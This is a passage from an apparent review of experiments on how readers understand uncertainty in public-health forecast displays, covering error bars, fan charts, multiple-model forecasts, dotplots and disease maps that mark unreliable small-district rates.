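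People with some statistical training confuse intervals with data in a related way. Hoekstra and colleagues cite a 2005 thesis by Fidler in which students misread a confidence interval in more than half of cases, for example as the range of the observed scores. This mistake makes differences between groups look much more dependable than they are. In the two-region example, the standard error bars run from 36 to 44 in the north and from 49 to 57 in the south. A reader who thinks the bars show how much hospitals differ will conclude that almost any southern hospital is busier than almost any northern one. With a standard deviation of 20 between hospitals, if we pair one hospital from each region, the southern one is busier in only about 68% of pairs. On a drug trial chart, the same mistake would make a modest average benefit look like a benefit to nearly every patient.

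Bars that show the spread across hospitals would prevent this error, and they would suit a manager who wants to know what one hospital may face. But they would not show how precisely the agency knows each average, so a regional planner comparing averages needs the standard error.

Readers also disagree about how likely the different values inside an interval are. In a 2010 study by Kalinowski, cited by Hoekstra and colleagues, a third of graduate students thought that all values within a confidence interval were equally likely. For a bell-shaped distribution, a value in the middle of a 95% interval is nearly seven times as likely as one at the edge. *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* (Kalinowski and colleagues, 2018) examined 101 Australian students and, according to Lytsy and colleagues, found several competing misconceptions about values inside and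 outside the interval.

Believing that all values in an interval are equally likely can change a decision. The one-week forecast in the fan chart example had a 95% interval from 27 to 59 and a 13% chance of exceeding a capacity of 50. A reader who spread the probability evenly across the interval would put that chance at nearly 30%. If a surge ward should open only when the chance reaches 20%, this misreading would lead the official to open it unnecessarily.

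### Four displays of CDC's influenza forecasts

The experiment whose displays most resembled those used in outbreaks took place in October 2020 and was partly funded by CDC. The experimenters recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed 301 responses. About 65% of participants had at least some college education, and none had to show that they worked in public health.

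Each participant saw one of four formats, all based on the same hypothetical forecast. The bar chart showed the probability of each possible outcome, unlike the charts discussed above, whose bars showed averages. The tree map divided a rectangle into areas of different sizes. The density curve was higher over more likely values. The fourth format was a 90% interval, which the experimenters called a confidence interval, although it is a prediction interval in the terms used here.

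Participants used their display to advise imaginary friends on four decisions. The director of a university health centre had to decide when to send vaccination reminders, and parents had to decide when to keep a four-year-old with a health condition home from daycare. A hospital manager had to choose how many patients with mild illness to transfer before the influenza peak, to keep beds free for severe cases. Someone with a weak immune system was wondering whether to travel the following week. For each decision, participants answered two questions with correct answers, one about the relevant value and one about the range it should fall in. The table gives the average number correct.

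| Decision | Bar chart | Tree map | Density curve | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination reminders | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Daycare | 1.70 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Hospital transfers | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 0.82 |
| Travel | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 1.31 |

Across the four decisions, participants with the bar chart answered about 6.0 of the eight questions correctly, and those with the interval answered about 4.6. Participants with the interval did worst on three decisions, but on the travel decision those with the density curve did worse.

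One of the two questions on hospital transfers seems to have been especially hard to answer from the interval. The average score (0.82) and standard deviation together imply that only about 8% of participants with the interval answered both questions correctly, while about two-thirds got exactly one right. On the other three decisions, between 40% and 50% of them got both right. With the bar chart, about 60% got both hospital questions right. The low hospital score is therefore weak evidence that intervals confuse people in general, or that they halve comprehension.

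The experimenters expected bars and rectangles, which separate outcomes into categories, to help with choosing a date, and curves and intervals to help with choosing an amount. They found no such effect. The bar chart did best on every decision. This may be because it was by far the most familiar format, but it also shows the probability of each outcome directly.

Participants could not tell how well they had understood. Comprehension and confidence had a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the two always rose together, while confidence and perceived helpfulness correlated at 0.60. On hospital transfers, participants with the interval rated their confidence at 3.11 out of 5 and those with the bar chart at 3.00. An agency that chose its charts by asking users which ones they found helpful would learn very little about which ones they understood.

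The better-understood chart did not lead to detectably different advice either. Participants with the bar chart recommended transferring 29 patients on average, and those with the interval recommended 41. The answers varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance, but they are also compatible with a true difference of nearly 30 patients. The experiment was too small to show whether misreading the interval would change what a hospital does.

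### Did careless respondents produce the low scores for medical background?

Surprisingly, the 100 participants (out of 301) who reported knowledge or work experience in medicine or epidemiology scored 1.66 points lower out of eight than the others, after adjustment for education, familiarity with the display, time spent and other characteristics. Each extra point of familiarity, on a five-point scale, was associated with a score 0.32 points lower. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the people most likely to use outbreak forecasts have trouble understanding them.

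The experimenters suggest that familiarity made people overconfident and less careful. But some participants may have clicked through the survey without reading it. Online workers who answer "yes" or choose high ratings by default would report a medical background and a familiar display, finish quickly, and get the questions wrong. The data fit this explanation, since participants who reported a medical background also reported more familiarity and education, spent less time on the survey, and were slightly more confident in their advice.

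A rough calculation shows how many participants would have to be careless to produce this gap. The average score was 5.3 out of 8, so a gap of 1.66 implies averages of about 5.9 for participants without a medical background and 4.2 for those with one. Suppose that attentive participants averaged 5.9 whatever their background, and that all the careless ones claimed medical experience. If careless participants averaged 2, about 43 of the 100 who reported medical experience would have to be careless. If they got nothing right, the number falls to 28.

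Those numbers are high but possible. The experimenters had already discarded 69 of 370 completed surveys because the internet address or location was invalid, which suggests that the pool contained many doubtful respondents. However, people who clicked at random would be as likely to deny a medical background as to claim one, which would lower both groups' scores, so the explanation is most plausible if careless participants tended to answer "yes".

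The experimenters checked for inattention. For each decision, participants selected the considerations that mattered from a list with one absurd option, such as the airport terminal at which a traveller would arrive. Twenty people chose the absurd option all four times, and removing them changed none of the patterns. This is only weak evidence against carelessness, because anyone who avoided the absurd option even once passed the check. Someone who ticked each option by coin toss would pass 15 times out of 16. Adjusting for the time spent does not rule out carelessness either, since people can leave a survey open while doing something else.

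Carelessness could therefore explain the whole gap, though nothing shows directly that it did. The studies of researchers give another reason for caution, because experience made almost no difference to the Dutch results but appears to make people considerably worse at reading the displays here. To find out whether clinicians read these displays worse than other people, researchers would have to test clinicians whose jobs had been confirmed.

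### Putting the range into words

Many officials and most members of the public see intervals in sentences rather than on charts. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, tested such sentences in two online trials, with data from 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway. Participants read a summary of a real experiment on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Only some versions gave the margin of error. The versions also described the overall strength of the evidence in plain language, in the standard wording of GRADE (a system for rating medical evidence), or not at all.

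The margin of error meant that glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the chance of infection. Among participants who saw the margin, 27% in Norway and 28% in the United States chose the correct statement, compared with about 2% in each country among those who did not see it. This comparison overstates the benefit of showing the margin, because participants who did not see it could not have known the answer and should have chosen "don't know". Fewer than 5% chose that option, with or without the margin.

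Nearly three-quarters of the people who saw the margin misunderstood it. The question offered four statements, so guessing at random would give the correct answer 25% of the time. Some of those who answered correctly may have been confused by the extra numbers and guessed.

A plain-language description of the evidence worked better for a different question, how sure one can be that glasses help. The correct answer was that the evidence is mixed, but more unsure than sure. In the United States, plain language raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 37%. In Norway, the share rose from 42% to 53%, although that increase could be due to chance. GRADE wording had no clear benefit across the two trials.

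Adding the margin of error to the plain description undid much of the gain, because more participants then called the evidence "very unsure". When they saw both, 28% in the United States and 37% in Norway answered correctly. Both pieces of information were accurate, but together they made people more doubtful than the evidence warranted. Officials who get a range, a verbal rating and a list of caveats in one briefing may react the same way, though no officials took part in these trials.

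The wording also affected what people intended to do. In the American trial, 36% of those who saw neither a margin nor a description of the evidence said they would likely wear or recommend glasses during a COVID-19 surge. Adding the margin and either plain or GRADE wording lowered this share by about 21 percentage points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how inconvenient wearing glasses is, which the trials did not measure.

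The fear that admitting uncertainty reduces trust has some basis. Holst and colleagues cite an earlier pair of trials in which people tended to assume that evidence was good when a message did not mention its quality. Telling them that the quality was low reduced their trust, their belief that the measure worked and their willingness to adopt it. An agency should accept this loss of trust, since the trust rested on a false assumption.

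### Which errors a legend or a new design can remove

A legend can state whether bars show a standard error, a confidence interval or the spread of the data, but the reader still has to know how these differ. Belia and colleagues' respondents also needed a rule for judging when two averages differ, which a label such as "95% confidence interval" does not provide. Readers would not need that rule if the chart plotted the difference between the averages with its own interval.

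A legend might also prevent some deterministic construal errors if it explained that the forecast is for a single number of admissions in a single week, with a 90% chance of falling in this range. With only the label "90% interval", readers could still imagine a low week and a high week. Experiments would have to test the fuller wording, because the American and Norwegian trials show how easily people misunderstand an accurate sentence.

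Showing intervals instead of statements about significance reduces a common error, the belief that a non-significant result means no effect. Lytsy and colleagues report that 39% of Australian students made this mistake when shown a significance test result, compared with 13% when shown a confidence interval. An official who makes this error could abandon a useful measure because a small trial did not prove that it worked.

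The benefit of showing an interval depends on how readers use it. Lytsy and colleagues describe a study in which 330 published researchers compared two similar results, only one of which was statistically significant. Among those who saw confidence intervals, 95% of those who interpreted them without mentioning significance correctly judged the results to be similar, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. The people who avoided significance may have understood statistics better to begin with, so teaching others to avoid it might help less than these figures suggest. In another experiment, 66 doctoral students made fewer errors overall with intervals than with p-values, but more of them changed their confidence abruptly at the conventional threshold for significance.

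## Experiments on fan charts and multiple forecasts

### How forecast charts change people's sense of risk

Most of the experiments on error bars used one estimate for one date. During COVID-19, people more often saw line charts of past deaths that continued with a forecast for the next few weeks. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues tested whether the way such a chart shows uncertainty changes how much danger readers think they face (*Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, 2022).

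They recruited 2,549 residents of California and New York in October and December 2020 through Prolific, an online research panel. Participants answered 12 questions on seven-point scales, such as how great the risk was that they, a healthy 22-year-old or a healthy 78-year-old would catch COVID-19 within two weeks. Each participant then spent at least 90 seconds studying one chart of deaths in their state and answered the questions again.

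In October, 16 groups of about 75 Californians each saw a different chart. Half of the charts showed weekly deaths, which were falling, and half showed total deaths since the start of the pandemic, which can only rise or stay level. Each chart showed past deaths either alone or with one of seven forecast displays: an average with no uncertainty shown, a 50% interval, a 95% interval, three forecasts spanning the 50% interval, three spanning the 95% interval, six forecasts, or all 35 available. The December experiment repeated some of these designs and added new ones. The table gives the average change in rated risk among Californians for the main designs.

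| Forecast shown | October | December |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 forecasts | +0.14 | not tested |
| Six forecasts | +0.13 | +0.41 |
| None, past deaths only | +0.13 | +0.21 |
| 95% interval | +0.09 | +0.19 (no central line) |
| Average only | +0.03 | not tested |
| 50% interval | −0.03 | +0.26 |

These changes are small, given that individual ratings on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of nearly 2. The slope of the curve also seems to have mattered more than the display of uncertainty. In October, the charts of total deaths raised perceived risk, but the charts of weekly deaths did not. By December, the weekly charts also raised perceived risk in California, where weekly deaths were climbing steeply, but had no clear effect in New York, where weekly deaths were nearly level.

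The display did matter when Californians saw falling weekly deaths. Their ratings of risk went down with a 50% interval, but not with any other design. Padilla and colleagues conclude that health agencies should reconsider their heavy use of intervals and choose a display to suit the public response they want. However, they acknowledge that the risk questions had no correct answers. Deaths were falling, so people who became less worried may have read the chart well. If an agency chose the six-forecast chart because it causes more alarm, it could not assume that people understood the forecasts better.

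It is also unclear why six forecasts had the largest effect in December. A modeller on the research team chose the six, and a different six might have risen less steeply.

### Trust in simple charts

A multiple forecast visualisation is a chart that shows forecasts from several models. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) asked how many forecasts such a chart should contain. In November 2021, 200 Americans rated their trust in 16 charts from 0 to 100. Every chart showed the same past COVID-19 deaths in the United States, followed by a 95% interval, a single median forecast, or two to 15 separate forecasts.

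Participants trusted the 95% interval most, rating it about 10 points above the single median forecast, 20 points above nine forecasts and 36 points above two. Trust rose as the number of forecasts increased from two to somewhere between six and nine, and then levelled off. Drawing the forecasts in different colours rather than in grey lowered trust by about five points.

The levelling-off point changed in a second experiment with 299 people, where the forecasts stayed roughly within the 95% interval. Trust peaked at seven forecasts without a clear plateau. It levelled off after seven forecasts when the researchers added an unusually optimistic forecast to every chart, and after five when they added an unusually pessimistic one. Many participants could not tell the lines apart in the crowded charts. Of those who saw 15 forecasts without an added extreme forecast, only 29% could count them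 to within one.

When explaining their ratings, about 14% of participants wrote that they trusted charts more if they showed more models, and about 6% that they trusted them less. One participant trusted both many models and a single model, because a single model gave an impression of certainty. Similarly, Holst and colleagues reported that with written messages, people assumed the evidence was good if nobody mentioned its quality.

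The high trust in intervals might have come from the "95%" in the label, so Padilla and colleagues showed 800 more people the same chart with four different labels. Average trust was 51 when the band was labelled a 25% interval, 53 for 50%, 70 for 95% and 67 for 99%. The researchers were worried that people trusted a "25%" interval about as much as a "50%" one.

The right ratings are hard to determine because an interval's level does not measure the forecaster's reliability. A forecaster whose 25% intervals contain a quarter of outcomes is perfectly reliable. But the label does change what the chart means. If a band of a given width has only a 25% chance of containing the outcome, the forecast is about six times as uncertain as one for which the same band is a 95% interval, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Participants seem to have distinguished only between high and low labels, which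 could mislead an official who compares charts from two agencies that shade different intervals.

The preference for simple charts may also depend on seeing the alternatives. In the first two experiments, each participant rated all 16 charts and could compare them. *Striking a Balance* (2024), a later study of multiple forecasts, gave each participant only one type of chart and found few differences in trust between an interval, a single average and a full set of forecasts. A minister who sees the same design every week may respond more like these participants.

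### Whether more forecasts lead to better predictions

After each trust rating in the 2021 experiments, participants predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. Deaths fell by 32%, from 8,457 a week to 5,716. Padilla and colleagues scored a predicted fall as −1, no change as 0 and a rise as +1, so a lower average meant more accurate predictions.

People predicted poorly with the 95% interval and the single median, although they trusted these displays most. In the first experiment, the average score, where lower is better, was 0.68 lower with five forecasts than with the interval, 0.54 lower with nine and 0.49 lower with 15. The researchers concluded that predictions improve as forecasts are added, up to about five to seven.

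The number of forecasts cannot fully explain these results, though. In the first experiment, four forecasts did no better than the interval, while five did best. In the second, which used a different selection of models, just two forecasts lowered the score by 0.67. Each number of forecasts was tested with only one fixed selection of models, so the results may depend on which models the researchers added at each step. The figure of five to seven describes these particular charts, and using it as a design rule would be risky.

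Scoring people against the outcome can also penalize them for reading a chart correctly. If the median forecast pointed to little change, a participant who answered "stay the same" had read the chart correctly, even if the forecast was wrong. In the second experiment, adding a pessimistic forecast moved people's predictions away from a fall in deaths, and this counted against the chart because deaths fell. In a week when deaths rose, the same chart would have scored well. Padilla and colleagues accept that judging predictions this way may be an oversimplification.

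The scores also leave out everyone who answered "unsure". In the second experiment, 49 of 99 people gave that answer with two forecasts, compared with five for the interval. When the researchers drew an extreme forecast beside the interval, between 20 and 24 of 100 were unsure.

*Striking a Balance* avoids part of this problem by using forecasts from five dates. Its two experiments, with 695 and 389 people, presented American COVID-19 deaths as deaths from an unnamed disease. Participants clicked on the chart to mark how many deaths they expected in four weeks, and then marked the range of possible outcomes. The eight chart designs ranged from showing all the forecasts (between 24 and 44) to showing a single interval or a single average line.

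The most successful design showed eight forecasts. A computer sorted all the forecasts into eight clusters by their values in the final week, and the chart showed one from each. In the first experiment, participants' best guesses were about 16% closer to the outcome with this design than with a chart of all the forecasts, and in the second they were about 11% closer. Participants were also less surprised when they learned the outcome, by about nine points on a 100-point scale.

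With a single interval, participants made best guesses about as good as with the full set of forecasts, but the odds that their ranges contained the outcome were about 45% lower, although the ranges were almost as wide. With only an average line, the ranges were much narrower and the odds were more than 80% lower.

The eight-forecast design may have done well partly because of the dates tested. It shows one forecast per cluster, so a single outlier gets as much space as 20 models that agree. This exaggerates the chance of an unusual outcome, which helps readers when most of the models turn out to be wrong. The researchers classified the forecasts as agreeing with the outcome on only one of the five dates. The same design could make readers expect extremes too often when a forecasting system's intervals have good coverage, as the English 90% intervals did in the winter of 2024–25.

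### When the models disagree

During the 2018–19 influenza season, 23 teams sent forecasts from 38 models to CDC, and the models often disagreed about when the season would peak. *What Flu Forecasting Taught Us About Visualizing Uncertainty* describes Viziflu, a web tool that Brennen, Sieniawski and George designed for analysts in CDC's influenza division. The tool shows each model's probability that the season will peak in each week.

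They tested the tool on online workers rather than the analysts. Participants saw one, three or nine forecasts, looked up values, and judged when influenza was likely to peak. They answered 80% of the look-up questions correctly. Those who saw more forecasts found the task more demanding and may have made more mistakes, even on questions about a single forecast.

The number of forecasts also affected how firmly people held their conclusions. When the forecasts agreed, participants who saw several expressed 10% more conviction than those who saw one. When the forecasts conflicted, participants who saw several expressed 17% less, even if they reached the same general conclusion. This response is broadly reasonable, since agreement between models is some evidence that they are right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share data or assumptions, as the English models did when they all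 missed the ten-week cycle in admissions. Brennen and colleagues call their study exploratory and give no sample size, so the percentages are best treated as hypotheses.

Disagreement between models may also make people less willing to learn from a forecast. According to Padilla and colleagues, Leffrang and Müller asked people to estimate future COVID-19 hospitalisations before and after seeing a chart. Participants who saw many curves moved their estimates towards the forecast less than those who saw a single line or a 95% interval. Some readers also misunderstand why models differ. In the 2021 trust experiments, 35 of 499 participants thought that each forecast used data from different states, although the forecasts were all labelled on the chart as covering the whole country.

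CDC's solution was to publish both the individual forecasts and a median-based summary. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025), in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, tested whether it matters which one people see. In April 2021, 309 Americans advised hypothetical friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school. The friends' limit was 300 new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people. Participants first saw the summary, ten forecasts from CDC's modelling teams with their individual intervals, or both. Those who started with only one display then saw the other added to it.

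| First display | Average width of participants' 95% range | Width after seeing both | Advised school at first | Advised school after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 414 | 296 | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Summary | 256 | 403 | 49.0% | 47.1% |
| Both together | 305 | – | 55.4% | – |

People who started with the ten forecasts gave wider ranges on average and were the least willing to recommend school. Two of the ten forecasts had unusually high upper limits, and Yang and colleagues think these outliers explain the difference. A minority of participants probably produced most of the difference in width, since a rank-based test, which gives less weight to extreme answers, found no difference between the groups.

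Once everyone had seen both displays, the groups' ranges no longer differed significantly, but their advice still did. Participants who had seen the ten forecasts first remained the most cautious, which suggests that people settle on a decision early and do not revisit it when their estimate changes. Yang and colleagues recommend showing the forecasts and the summary together from the start. The results support this if the aim is to keep display order from influencing decisions, but they do not show that the resulting advice is better.

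Many people gave advice that contradicted their own estimates. In the group that saw both displays at once, 36 of 101 people thought cases would be below the friends' limit, but 56 recommended school. So at least 20 recommended school while expecting cases to exceed the limit. The same calculation gives at least 17 of 104 in each of the other two groups. Perhaps they thought the limit was too strict. A display can only help people estimate cases, and in this experiment their estimates did not determine their advice.

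In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested whether the order of the ten forecasts matters. They showed 316 people the forecasts in random order, sorted by central value, or sorted by interval width. Sorting by width made the outliers stand out, and participants who saw that order gave ranges averaging 839, compared with 657 for random order. The difference disappeared when the display included the summary. This time participants decided whether to recommend vaccinating a child against influenza. More than 90% of every group recommended it, so the experiment could not show whether the wider ranges would have changed a closer decision.

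Bannister, Blackwell and colleagues (2021) made a rare comparison between lay readers and self-described decision-makers. In *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections*, they asked 380 people to read the average, lowest and highest projected warming from ten displays of the same 15 climate models. Participants read values most accurately from a dot plot, which marks the average as a dot with a line for the range, and poorly from a heat map. When reading the average, the 18 decision-makers and environmental managers made errors about twice as large as the scientists', while the general public's were about 1.6 times as large. With only 18 people in that group, the study can't show that decision-makers do worse than the public, but it gives no sign that they do better.

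### Dots to count and draws to watch

Two newer displays are meant to make probabilities easier to see by showing them as things a reader can count. A quantile dotplot shows a forecast for one date as a small number of equally likely dots. To make one with 20 dots, the forecaster divides the distribution into 20 slices with a probability of 5% each, places a dot in the middle of each slice, and stacks dots that would otherwise overlap.

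In the fan chart example, the one-week forecast has a median of 40 admissions, and a hospital with a capacity of 50 has a 13% chance of exceeding it. On a dotplot of this forecast, three of the 20 dots lie above 50. If the capacity is 45, six dots lie above it, and the true chance is 28%. If a surge ward is worth opening when the chance exceeds 20%, the manager should open it when more than four dots lie above capacity. This rule gives the right answer in both cases, and the manager doesn't need to know what a percentile is to use it. The usual fan chart, with its 50% and 95% bands, gives a clear answer only in the second case, where capacity lies inside the inner band. In the first case, capacity lies between the tops of the two bands, so the manager has to guess.

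A dotplot with twenty dots shows no dot for an outcome with a probability below 2.5%, so it is unsuitable when the loss is more than 40 times the cost of acting. A dotplot also covers only one date, so an official planning for a whole season would need a dotplot of the season's peak.

Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, summarise the early tests of dotplots. Kay and colleagues developed the display in 2016 for predictions of bus arrival times, and found that people estimated probabilities more consistently from dotplots than from a smooth density curve. In 2018, Fernandes and colleagues found that dotplots led to better decisions under risk than intervals, density curves or written descriptions. In another study, people combined uncertain estimates from several sources better with dotplots or density curves than with intervals or single numbers. These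 results are consistent with the influenza experiment of October 2020, in which the bar chart of probabilities worked better than the interval. None of the dotplot tests involved an outbreak or public officials.

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which every frame shows one random draw from the forecast. For the hospital, successive frames might show 38, 47, 33 and 52 admissions. After watching many frames, the viewer gets a sense of how often admissions exceed 50. Hullman, Resnick and Adar reported in 2015 that viewers of such animations were more reliable than viewers of error bars at judging how often one quantity would exceed another.

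The drawback is that viewers see only a sample. If the chance of exceeding capacity is 13%, someone who watches 20 frames will see between two and three shortages on average. But about 6% of viewers will see none, and about 11% will see five or more and may open the ward unnecessarily. Watching for longer reduces the problem but takes patience. Animations also do not work in a printed briefing, and they may not make people more careful. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Witt and Clegg in which people were less likely to evacuate after seeing animated hurricane paths.

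*Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of showing uncertainty on a forecast chart: a plain band, overlapping bands, a band that fades towards its edges, circles that shrink as values become less likely, and coloured markers. The 94 participants, who came from various fields, estimated the probability that a future value would fall in a given range. They did clearly worst with the coloured markers and performed similarly with the other designs.

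A second test is closer to public health practice because its 31 participants worked in local health authorities, medicine and neuroscience. They did slightly better with the shrinking circles than with the fading band, though the difference could be due to chance. In about a third of the tasks, participants reported that they did not have enough information to answer. They wanted to know how an interval relates to a likelihood and how accurate the model had been. An agency could supply both in a few lines of text, whichever design it uses.

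### Whether readers use a forecaster's stated confidence

A chart shows only the uncertainty the model calculates. Forecasters often know of other sources of uncertainty, such as poor reporting from a region or an upcoming holiday, and they can add a statement like "low confidence" to the chart. Padilla, Powell and colleagues tested whether readers take such statements into account.

Ninety online workers managed an imaginary aid budget for alpaca farmers in Peru. Each night, they saw a dotplot of the forecast low temperature and decided whether to send blankets. Sending blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000. As in the ward example, the right threshold is the cost divided by the loss, here about 17%, so participants should have sent blankets when at least four of the 20 dots were at or below freezing. They earned a small bonus based on the money they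 had left.

Without a statement of confidence, participants took slightly too much risk, judged by this threshold. They became more cautious when text under the chart gave the forecasters' confidence as high, medium or low, and the lower the confidence, the more cautious they were. When the stated confidence was low, they sent blankets more often than the displayed probabilities justified. About half the participants barely changed their decisions, though. In a second experiment, another 90 people became more cautious both when the dots were more spread out and when the stated confidence was low.

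Practice may explain some of the change, because the forecasts without a statement always came first. The comparison between high, medium and low confidence does not have this problem, because those forecasts came in random order.

*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) extended the test to forecasts over time in three experiments with 923 people. Participants played an electricity grid operator who had to decide whether to shut off power before strong winds could start a wildfire. They saw the past hour's wind speed and a forecast for the next hour with a 50% interval. The payments made it worthwhile to shut off the power if the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%.

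When forecasters expressed low confidence, participants were more likely to shut off the power if the forecast gave a 25% chance of dangerous wind, but less likely if the chance was 50% or 75%. High confidence made little difference compared with no statement. Fygenson and colleagues interpret the effect of low confidence as people becoming less sure of what the forecast called for. The 2021 study could have missed such a pattern because its main statistical model allowed a confidence statement to push decisions in only one direction across all temperatures.

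Only the first of these effects is easy to defend. Suppose low confidence means that the true uncertainty is twice as large as the chart shows. For a bell-shaped forecast, a displayed chance of 25% then becomes about 37%, which is just enough to justify shutting off the power. But a chance of 50% stays at 50%, and a chance of 75% falls only to about 63%, so both are still well above the threshold. Someone who leaves the power on because the forecasters are unsure has treated doubt about the forecast as evidence that the danger is small. In an outbreak, an official making the same mistake would delay opening a ward because the modellers had little confidence in a forecast that demand would probably exceed capacity.

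Fygenson and colleagues point out that there is no agreed answer to how much a low-confidence statement should change a decision. In their experiments, participants' pay depended on outcomes that followed the displayed probabilities, regardless of the stated confidence. If forecasters can say how much wider the band should be, they should probably widen it and keep the verbal statement for doubts that are hard to quantify.

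Forecasters can state their confidence in text or with a visual code. Coloured icons and coloured bands had much the same effect on decisions as text, but participants associated red, yellow and green with danger more than with uncertainty. A red band for "low confidence" could therefore look like a warning of a severe outbreak. Adding a dark fog around the band made people more cautious at low probabilities, perhaps because it also looked threatening.

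Fygenson and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with the same wildfire task, people were more cautious when they saw a 95% interval than when they saw a 50% interval of the same forecast. People seem to have acted whenever the interval crossed the danger line. With a 50% interval, this means acting when the chance of crossing the line is above 25%, which happened to suit the payments in the experiment, but with a 95% interval the threshold drops to 2.5%. If officials use the same shortcut, the bands an agency chooses to draw on a fan chart will affect how cautious they are.

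### Uncertain projections and public support

An agency may worry that the public will stop supporting its policies if it admits how uncertain its projections are. Kreps and Kriner (2020) studied this in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. They measured trust in science and support for science-based policies, but not whether people understood the projections.

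In these experiments, emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts, and playing it down could increase support in the short term. When projections were later reversed, however, that gain could shrink, and trust in science could even fall. Criticism of the science by Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism by Republicans.

Given these findings, leaving out the uncertainty band to win public support is risky. During an outbreak, a health agency issues new projections every week or so, and some will contradict earlier ones. A single projection without a band might win more support for the first restrictions, but the agency will probably need the public's trust again when the numbers change.

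## Experiments on maps with hatched, faded or blurred areas

A map uses both axes for location, so it can't show uncertainty as a band the way a fan chart does. Mapmakers have to show each district's uncertainty with colour, texture or a second map. Readers may then be unsure whether a pale or hatched district has little disease or little data.

### Why small districts mislead

Suppose one district has 2 cases of a disease among 1,000 residents and another has 200 among 100,000. Both rates are 2 per 1,000, so both districts get the same colour on a map of rates. But the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.2 to 7.2 per 1,000 in the small district and from about 1.7 to 2.3 in the large one.

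Small districts also cluster at both ends of the colour scale. If 100 districts of 1,000 people all had a true rate of 2 per 1,000, about 14 would report no cases and about five would report a rate of 5 or more. Among 100 districts of 100,000 people with the same true rate, about 95 would report between 1.7 and 2.3. The darkest and palest districts would therefore all be small, and an official who sent help to the darkest ones would be responding to chance variation.

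Sparsely populated districts make this worse because they are often large and catch the eye. Kronenfeld and Wong (2017) report in *Visualizing statistical significance of disease clusters using cartograms* that 75% of Americans live in census tracts that cover 3.5% of the country's land.

Statisticians often smooth the rates before mapping them. Suppose the true rates of all districts average 2 per 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.7. In a simple model, this prior knowledge is equivalent to 8 cases among 4,000 people, so the modeller adds 8 to each district's cases and 4,000 to its population. A small district with 5 cases among 1,000 people then has a smoothed rate of 13 in 5,000, or 2.6 per 1,000, while smoothing barely changes the rate of a large district with the same raw rate. The table also gives two exceedance probabilities, the chances that the true rate is above a stated threshold.

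| Cases and residents | Raw rate per 1,000 | 95% confidence interval | Smoothed rate | Chance that the rate is above 2 | Chance that it is above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.2–7.2 | 2.0 | 46% | 7% |
| 200 in 100,000 | 2 | 1.7–2.3 | 2.0 | 49% | almost 0 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 5 | 1.6–11.7 | 2.6 | 79% | 27% |
| 500 in 100,000 | 5 | 4.6–5.5 | 4.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

An official can compare an exceedance probability directly with a decision threshold. If a mobile clinic costs a fifth of the loss it prevents in a district where the rate is above 3, it is worth sending when the chance of such a rate is above 20%. The small district with 5 cases meets this threshold, although its smoothed rate is below 3.

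But exceedance probabilities depend heavily on the prior. If the modeller knew nothing about other districts and used a prior that treated all rates as equally likely, the chance that the district with 2 cases has a rate above 3 would be 42% instead of 7%. An official cannot tell from the map which prior the modeller chose.

### Ways to mark a weak estimate

*How to Assess Visual Communication of Uncertainty?* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe, 2014), a review of 44 user studies, distinguishes separable from integral displays. Readers can take in the data and the uncertainty independently in a separable display, but not in an integral one. Hatching is usually separable, because the district's colour remains visible between the lines. Fading is usually integral, because a pale red could mean a moderate rate or a high but uncertain one.

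On a map of raw rates, the small district with 5 cases would be dark red. A mapmaker could hatch it, fade it, blur its edges, or leave it dark and mark it as unreliable on a second map beside the first. The mapmaker could also suppress the rate, leaving the district blank or giving it the same neutral colour as other districts with little data. An exceedance map with a threshold of 3 would colour the district by its 27% probability of exceeding that threshold, instead of by its rate.

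Exceedance maps resemble maps of statistical significance. Kronenfeld and Wong criticize significance maps because the reader cannot tell a very high rate in a small population from a slightly raised rate in a large one. If the national rate is 2 per 1,000, for example, a rate of 6 in a district of 1,000 people and a rate of 2.3 in a district of 100,000 both have a p-value of about 0.02. An official choosing where to send doctors would want to be able to tell these two districts apart.

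Textures also lack a fixed meaning. Kronenfeld and Wong describe two health mapping systems that both put black dots over coloured districts. In the British system, denser dots marked more statistically significant rates, while in the Californian one, dots marked less stable estimates. Someone used to one system could read the other backwards and trust the wrong districts' figures.

### Hatching and clusters on mortality maps

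*Visualizing georeferenced data* (MacEachren, Brewer and Pickle, 1998) tested three ways of marking unreliable death rates. The first put a map of reliability next to the map of rates. The second used colour for the rate and laid a texture over unreliable areas. The third used different properties of colour for the rate and its reliability.

With the texture, readers recognised unreliable data and could still notice clusters and describe patterns in the death rates. When colour showed both the rates and their reliability, readers had trouble seeing clusters that included some unreliable areas. They also found it hard to consider the rate and its reliability separately.

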